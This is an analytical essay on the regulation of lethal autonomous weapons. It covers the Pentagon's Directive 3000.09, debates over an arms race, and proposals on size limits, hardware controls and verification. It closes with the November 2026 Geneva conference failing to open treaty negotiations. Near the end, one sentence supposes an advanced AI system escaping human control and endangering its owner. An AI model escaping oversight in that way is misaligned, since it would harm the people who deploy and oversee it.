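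A useful rule has to specify which decisions people must make. Demanding only that a human be "involved" is not enough, because even the passenger in Scharre's driverless car would count as involved.

### What the Pentagon requires

The US policy that Scharre helped write in 2012, Directive 3000.09, takes this approach. Its 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, defines an autonomous weapon by what the human no longer does after activation, so the definition applies to any kind of machine.

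Above all, the directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or stop or ask for further instructions. Its use must comply with the laws of war. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before development and again before troops receive them. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including supervised defences against incoming missiles, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive it when the military need is urgent.

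None of this requires a human in the loop. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that senior American officers often talk as if it did, but that this is not official policy. An official told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added ethical principles, an approval flowchart and a working group, but no major new limits.

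Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. This criticism is fair if the aim is to rule some weapons out, since the directive requires officials to examine a weapon carefully but then allows them to approve it. Scharre pointed out in 2020 that the United States was one of the few countries with a review stricter than the laws of war require, but he also saw good reasons to think its testing might still be insufficient.

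On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. The deadline fell in early September, so a new version may have altered some of the 2023 requirements. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that the directive's definition explicitly cover software that picks targets for a whole force of drones, as well as the drones themselves. Just Security argued in July that the directive needed tighter definitions but no overhaul. A Senate panel has also approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

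### Was there an arms race?

FLI's open letter had warned of a global AI arms race that would make autonomous weapons "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Scharre liked the phrase but thought it contained too many unstated assumptions. Political scientists generally use "arms race" for military spending that rises above the normal level of modernisation. Such a race can waste money that could have gone to schools or hospitals, or leave everyone in more danger, as tens of thousands of nuclear weapons on high alert did. Scharre thought a race to build autonomous weapons would be bad, but wanted its opponents to explain why.

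He also didn't think one was under way. In 2020 he struggled to name any military programme that was clearly meant to produce fully autonomous weapons, and he knew of none that a government had openly declared. Perry objected on game-theoretic grounds that if the weapons give an advantage in battle, every army that can afford them has a reason to invest, whatever it has announced. Scharre replied that armies also want weapons that work as intended and that an enemy can't hack, which favours human control. He added that bureaucratic habits and the politics of the defence industry slow armies down too.

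Russell was more worried in 2021. He said that the major powers had gone from being curious about the weapons to fearing that their enemies would build them first, and that arms races start this way. He thought such a race would be very hard to stop once it accelerated.

Scharre held to his view for several years. In *Evolving Technology, Confidence-Building Measures, and Autonomous Weapons*, a Harvard International Review interview from after 2020, he still saw no public evidence of American or Chinese programmes for fully autonomous weapons, though he acknowledged that secret ones might exist. He told the Carnegie Council and 80,000 Hours that AI received only about 1% of the US defence budget. Military leaders called AI their top priority but spent far more on the F-35 fighter.

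The American record in 2026 looks different. The Pentagon set up a Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in late 2025 with $225 million. CSIS reports that the group's budget request for fiscal year 2027 was roughly $54 billion, about 240 times as much. In April 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised a subordinate command for autonomous warfare. By the end of September he was planning a full combatant command, the 12th in the US military (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

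The new command doesn't prove that the United States has decided to build weapons in the class Scharre calls fully autonomous, because the money has only been requested and "autonomous warfare" can include drones that people still control. But one can no longer say that autonomy has a negligible place in military budgets. The reasoning also resembles what Perry and Russell described, and it suggests that a rival's weapon can speed up a competition before anyone has established what the weapon can do. CSIS urges the United States to experiment now because Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". Yet the same analysis says elsewhere that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy and that Russia has only come closest, with a drone called the V2U.

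### What Scharre argues now

Scharre told 80,000 Hours that a ban on all autonomous weapons is "just not realistic", since no major military power supports one. He also thinks having no international rules is dangerous, and he would explore a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Armies have a stronger case for using autonomy against objects. For example, drones sent to destroy radars may not work without autonomy when the enemy jams their communications. He concedes that jamming in Ukraine creates a military case for autonomous attacks on people too, but considers it less critical.

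His moral argument for the narrower ban is that people may have no way to escape a weapon that targets them, even if it has made a mistake or they want to surrender. A soldier can climb out of a tank and run away from a weapon that targets tanks, but "can't stop being a person". This goes further than anything Scharre endorsed in 2020, when he only reported the arguments for going beyond existing law.

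## What rules did the guests propose, and what became of FLI's campaign?

Scharre's narrower ban would depend on what a weapon attacks. In the 2021 Future of Life Institute episode, Russell suggested basing a ban on a weapon's size instead, as a fallback in case the United States and Russia blocked a treaty against all lethal autonomous weapons. In November 2026, opposition from those two countries kept a UN conference from starting negotiations on binding rules.

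### Limits on size and production

Russell's compromise would let the major powers do as they liked with autonomous tanks and submarines, but would ban small weapons that attack people for everyone, because those would spread most easily and be the most useful for genocide. He suggested a minimum payload of perhaps five or 20 kilograms. The Harpy would be legal under either minimum, since by Russell's figure it carries 50 pounds (about 23 kilograms) of explosive.

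Russell's precedent was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which a group of mostly European powers gave up small explosive bullets but kept large explosive shells. He remembered the threshold as 400 grams of explosive, but the declaration's limit applies to the weight of the whole projectile. He was right about the humanitarian motive. An ordinary bullet already puts a soldier out of action, so one that explodes inside him only adds suffering. For the same reason, armies lost very little by accepting the ban. They would lose more under a ban on small autonomous weapons, because they now rely on small drones and jamming gives them a reason to make the drones autonomous. Even the 1868 limit did not hold as written. Twentieth-century aircraft fired explosive shells much lighter than 400 grams at each other, and governments came to treat the declaration as a rule about shooting people.

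Russell also wanted to control production. He cited chemical weapons to answer the common objection that a ban is pointless once the knowledge is public. Some of the reactions are simple enough for a high-school laboratory, yet the weapons have not spread widely. He credited stigma, strict national laws, and a treaty that involves industry in monitoring the production and sale of ingredients. For drones, governments would similarly list certain hardware, vet prospective buyers, and track quantities and purposes. He did not think anyone could control the software.

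Perry was confused by this, since an autonomous weapon seemed easier to build in a garage than a chemical one. Russell disagreed, but mainly replied that the controls only had to stop people from making a hundred thousand weapons. Even the Syrian government had needed several shell companies to get the materials for a large chemical weapons programme.

The comparison with chemicals makes the proposal look more workable than it is. The most dangerous chemicals have almost no civilian uses, whereas a small attack drone can use the same motors, batteries and cameras as a hobby drone. An inspector at a drone factory could count the drones and still not know whether they broke the rules.

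Kallenborn wanted to extend UN Security Council Resolution 1540 to keep the weapons away from terrorists. The 2004 resolution requires every state to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of private hands. It already covers drones specially designed to deliver such weapons, and Kallenborn would add drone swarms themselves. Governments might accept the extension more readily than a ban because it would not restrict their own armies. For the same reason, it would not restrain a dictator, and any permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. Kallenborn also had a lot of confidence in ordinary police and intelligence work, because terrorist groups have the same problems as other organisations. He recalled an al-Qaeda member who testified against the group because it had refused to pay for his wife's caesarean.

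### Could anyone check?

Perry suggested that a treaty might work without inspections because stigma had upheld the ban on biological weapons. Russell replied that the Soviet Union had expanded its biological weapons programme after signing that treaty. He accepted what he took to be the American position, that a treaty without verification may not be in a country's interest if others ignore it. Autonomous weapons make cheating even easier, because an army could build a weapon with a human in the loop and later remove the human with a software update. Russell thought inspecting the software was technically possible but a "non-starter" for this reason.

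Russell therefore proposed rules about hardware. The onboard computer could navigate and process images, but it would have no physical connection to the firing circuit, so only a remote signal could fire the weapon. He immediately pointed out that replacing the operator in a trailer in Nevada with another AI system would get around this, but the weapon would at least be slower and easier to jam. He also wanted a fixed ratio of weapons to human control stations. A country with a couple of hundred million weapons and five control stations would clearly not be planning to have people approve each attack. He called these two rules the "absolute minimum".

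The rule about firing circuits suits a drone that carries a gun better than one that is itself the bomb. If an operator arms a loitering munition early, its computer can still choose where it crashes. The treaty would therefore have to require arming at the last moment, but the weapon would then be useless if the enemy had already jammed its link, which is when armies most want autonomy. The ratio also assumes that inspectors can count control stations, which is feasible for trailers full of screens but much harder for goggles and handheld controllers.

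Kallenborn was more optimistic because he would look for violations after an attack. A swarm loses many drones, and investigators could examine the fallen ones to learn how they worked. The attack itself would also be evidence of autonomy, since people cannot steer thousands of drones at once. Other governments could then at least shame the attacker, or punish it as the United States did when it launched strikes on Syria after concluding that Syria had used sarin. Kallenborn did not expect this to work between major powers that were already at war.

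The Ukrainian investigators who studied the wreckage from Zaporizhzhia tried something similar. If they are right, investigators can learn from debris who or what chose the target. But Russia was already fighting Ukraine and under heavy sanctions, so the discovery puts little extra pressure on it. Wreckage may also show who made a weapon but not who used it. As Russell said, a mortar bomb made in Vietnam was not necessarily fired by the Vietnamese.

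None of these measures would reliably expose a secret programme like the Soviet one before an attack. That is a serious weakness if the aim is to stop a major power from cheating, but it matters less if the aim is to stop open sales, which Russell feared most. Soviet scientists developed biological weapons despite the ban, but no company advertises such weapons on its website.

### FLI's campaign

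FLI's open letter of July 2015, signed by many AI and robotics researchers, called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. *Slaughterbots* followed in 2017. In 2018 FLI published a pledge whose signatories, including Google DeepMind, promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. The letter had mainly asked governments to act, while the pledge committed its signatories to limit their own work but did not bind armies or the arms companies that supply them.

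Alongside the 2021 episode, FLI launched autonomousweapons.org, a website explaining the technology and the debate about rules. That June, Russell, Javorsky, Tegmark and FLI's Anthony Aguirre published *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Exist; They Must Be Banned* in IEEE Spectrum. Russell wrote another article for the Financial Times in August, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell Publishes Articles on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2021). Both titles called for a ban without mentioning the size limit Russell had suggested in February. FLI released a second *Slaughterbots* film late that year, shortly before a CCW review conference.

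Kallenborn approved of this style of campaigning. He said bans have usually come after armies have used a weapon widely, and that an earlier ban would need "a strong element of fear". Russell answered that governments had banned biological weapons before anyone used them to start a pandemic. In 1995, the CCW's members also banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them on a large scale.

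### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

By 2026 FLI was one of many organisations pressing for a binding treaty. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set that year as the deadline for starting negotiations, and the obvious opportunity to start them was the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November.

A group of government experts under a Dutch chair had already been drafting possible contents of an agreement since 2024. In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a good enough basis for negotiations. A year later, more than 70 countries shared this view, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), a page by Automated Decision Research, the research arm of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. In October 2026, 50 states led by Ireland proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol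 by that year's annual meeting, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), citing The Guardian. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Ireland, led a push to negotiate the treaty within one year.

Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, reports that the campaign's worldwide count was 130, against about a dozen opponents that included the United States, Israel and Russia. The 130 must include some countries outside the CCW, which has 128 members.

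A binding agreement could ban only some autonomous weapons. Edwards reports that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wanted to prohibit those that target people and those whose effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. The first prohibition closely resembles the narrower ban Scharre now says he would explore.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the talks. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that favours a treaty. Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but by Thursday evening its main parts were all in square brackets, which diplomats use for text they have not agreed. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday someone proposed a "framework protocol", though hardly anyone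 seemed to know what that was. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised agreement to any negotiations.

Supporters of a treaty made repeated concessions that night. At about two in the morning, the text still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", but it no longer said the instrument would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. The conference ended just before five on Saturday, 21 November. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that its members will keep talking until 2028.

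The word "elaborate" was already in the CCW's 2021 mandate, which was to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 the experts' task became to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The 2026 mandate is to elaborate an instrument. The members have made some progress, from discussing measures to drafting a whole document, but they still have not agreed that the document should be law.

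This helps explain why the reactions differed so much. Tegmark, speaking for FLI, called the result "an empty agreement that will drag out discussions for years". Beatrice Fihn, who founded Lex International, also complained of a two-year delay. But ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement", while admitting that the glass could look half full or half empty. The Swiss foreign ministry called it a "significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). A Swiss ambassador had chaired the conference, so the ministry had some reason to judge the result favourably.

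### Why some states said no, and why others stay

The United States largely favours letting each state set its own controls in line with the laws of war, according to The Guardian's reporting in Bot Mutiny. Britain did not support the Irish-led statement and has also argued from existing law. This is the redundancy argument that Scharre described to Perry. Russia's diplomats reportedly lacked instructions, which explains why they could not agree but not why Moscow had withheld permission. According to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, both countries want more freedom to develop the weapons. That is plausible, though no government describes its position that way. The Russian ambassador's old excuse, that the weapons were decades away, is hard to use now that Ukraine accuses Russia of firing them.

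Under its consensus rule, the CCW has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, according to Guardian reporting cited in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). A 2003 protocol on clearing unexploded munitions after a war is the one partial exception. Løvold concludes that states serious about limits must now pursue them elsewhere, presumably by writing a treaty without the countries that object, as campaigners did with landmines.

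The case for staying in the CCW is that a treaty without the United States and Russia would not bind two of the most important armies. Inside the CCW, both countries at least have to respond to the text. Some agreement on substance is possible, since the experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript of their chair's remarks to the preparatory committee. But Løvold says that the United States and Russia had heavily watered down that report too. A treaty among willing countries could help limit proliferation by creating a stigma and restricting exports from the countries that joined, but it would do much less to limit an arms race between countries that stayed out.

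### Is a weapons treaty really the easier case?

Perry asked listeners to consider throughout the 2020 Future of Life Institute episode how the world can deal with subtler problems, and eventually with the safety of very powerful AI, if it cannot agree that AI should not make the decision to kill. The argument assumes that autonomous weapons are the easier problem, so failure to solve it predicts failure on the harder ones.

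Javorsky made the stronger claim that early decisions about a technology change its future. She gave the ban on biological weapons part of the credit for biotechnology's good reputation, and blamed nuclear weapons for holding back nuclear power for decades. In her view, people who let AI kill based on sensor data would also lose much of their moral authority to make later decisions about AI. The historical examples are suggestive, but accidents and high costs also held back nuclear power.

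Scharre thought the specific rules might matter less than the practice of agreeing on them. If people are worried about advanced AI, he said, it makes sense for governments, scientists and militaries to build "institutional muscle memory" by setting some limits now. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, for example, grew out of relationships people formed while campaigning against landmines and cluster munitions. He did not consider autonomous weapons an existential risk unless someone connected them to nuclear launch decisions, an idea he called "basically nuts".

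Russell hoped that an agreement on weapons would weaken the idea that countries must race for dominance in AI. He expected human-level AI to be a source of almost unlimited wealth, which countries could share as easily as copies of a digital newspaper. He also favoured starting small. The United States and China had discussed ways to prevent accidental escalation, and any agreement there would build trust between their experts. Kallenborn thought norms would emerge once governments saw that a weapon made them less safe, so he wanted to start with the riskiest cases, such as swarms and autonomous control of nuclear weapons.

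Near the end of Future of Life Institute's *Bart Selman on the Promises and Perils of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Perry asked Selman, a Cornell professor who was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, about rules for autonomous weapons. Selman liked the principle that a human should always be in the loop, but he did not know how to apply it to defences that must react in a fraction of a second. He thought experts might have to judge each system separately. He still believed treaties were possible, because once countries sell these weapons, any group might get them. He called autonomous weapons "a useful starting place" because the issue was fairly clear, and said countries could later use the diplomatic channels to address other AI risks.

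The issue is less clear than Selman suggested, since many countries already own the kind of defences in his hard case. Military advantage is a bigger problem for Perry's argument. A country that gives up autonomous weapons may lose battles to one that does not, whereas a country that makes its own AI safer also protects itself, because an AI system that escapes human control would endanger its owner too. Russell's optimism about sharing AI supports the same objection. If most of the benefits of AI are not zero-sum but weapons largely are, weapons are an unusually hard place to begin.

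Verification may also be easier for advanced AI than for drones, because training the most powerful models takes huge data centres, which are much harder to hide than a software update. The Geneva result partly reflects the CCW's rules, which let a single country block a proposal that a hundred others support.

The failure still matters for advanced AI, because governments may come to see the technology mainly as a source of military power, and the same countries would then have the same reasons to refuse limits. A different voting rule would not help much, because a treaty on advanced AI would be worth little without the United States and China. Earlier in their interview, Perry raised a version of this problem with Selman, asking why anyone would share an invention that could make all later inventions. Selman replied that even a dominant country would have to worry about other countries'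 nuclear weapons, which is a reason for caution but gives that country little reason to share.

There has also been a small success since the interviews. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was not a treaty, provided for no inspections, and did not commit either country to giving up a weapon it wanted. But it covered one of the cases Kallenborn had considered most dangerous, and the two governments agreed to it while the Geneva talks were still going on.
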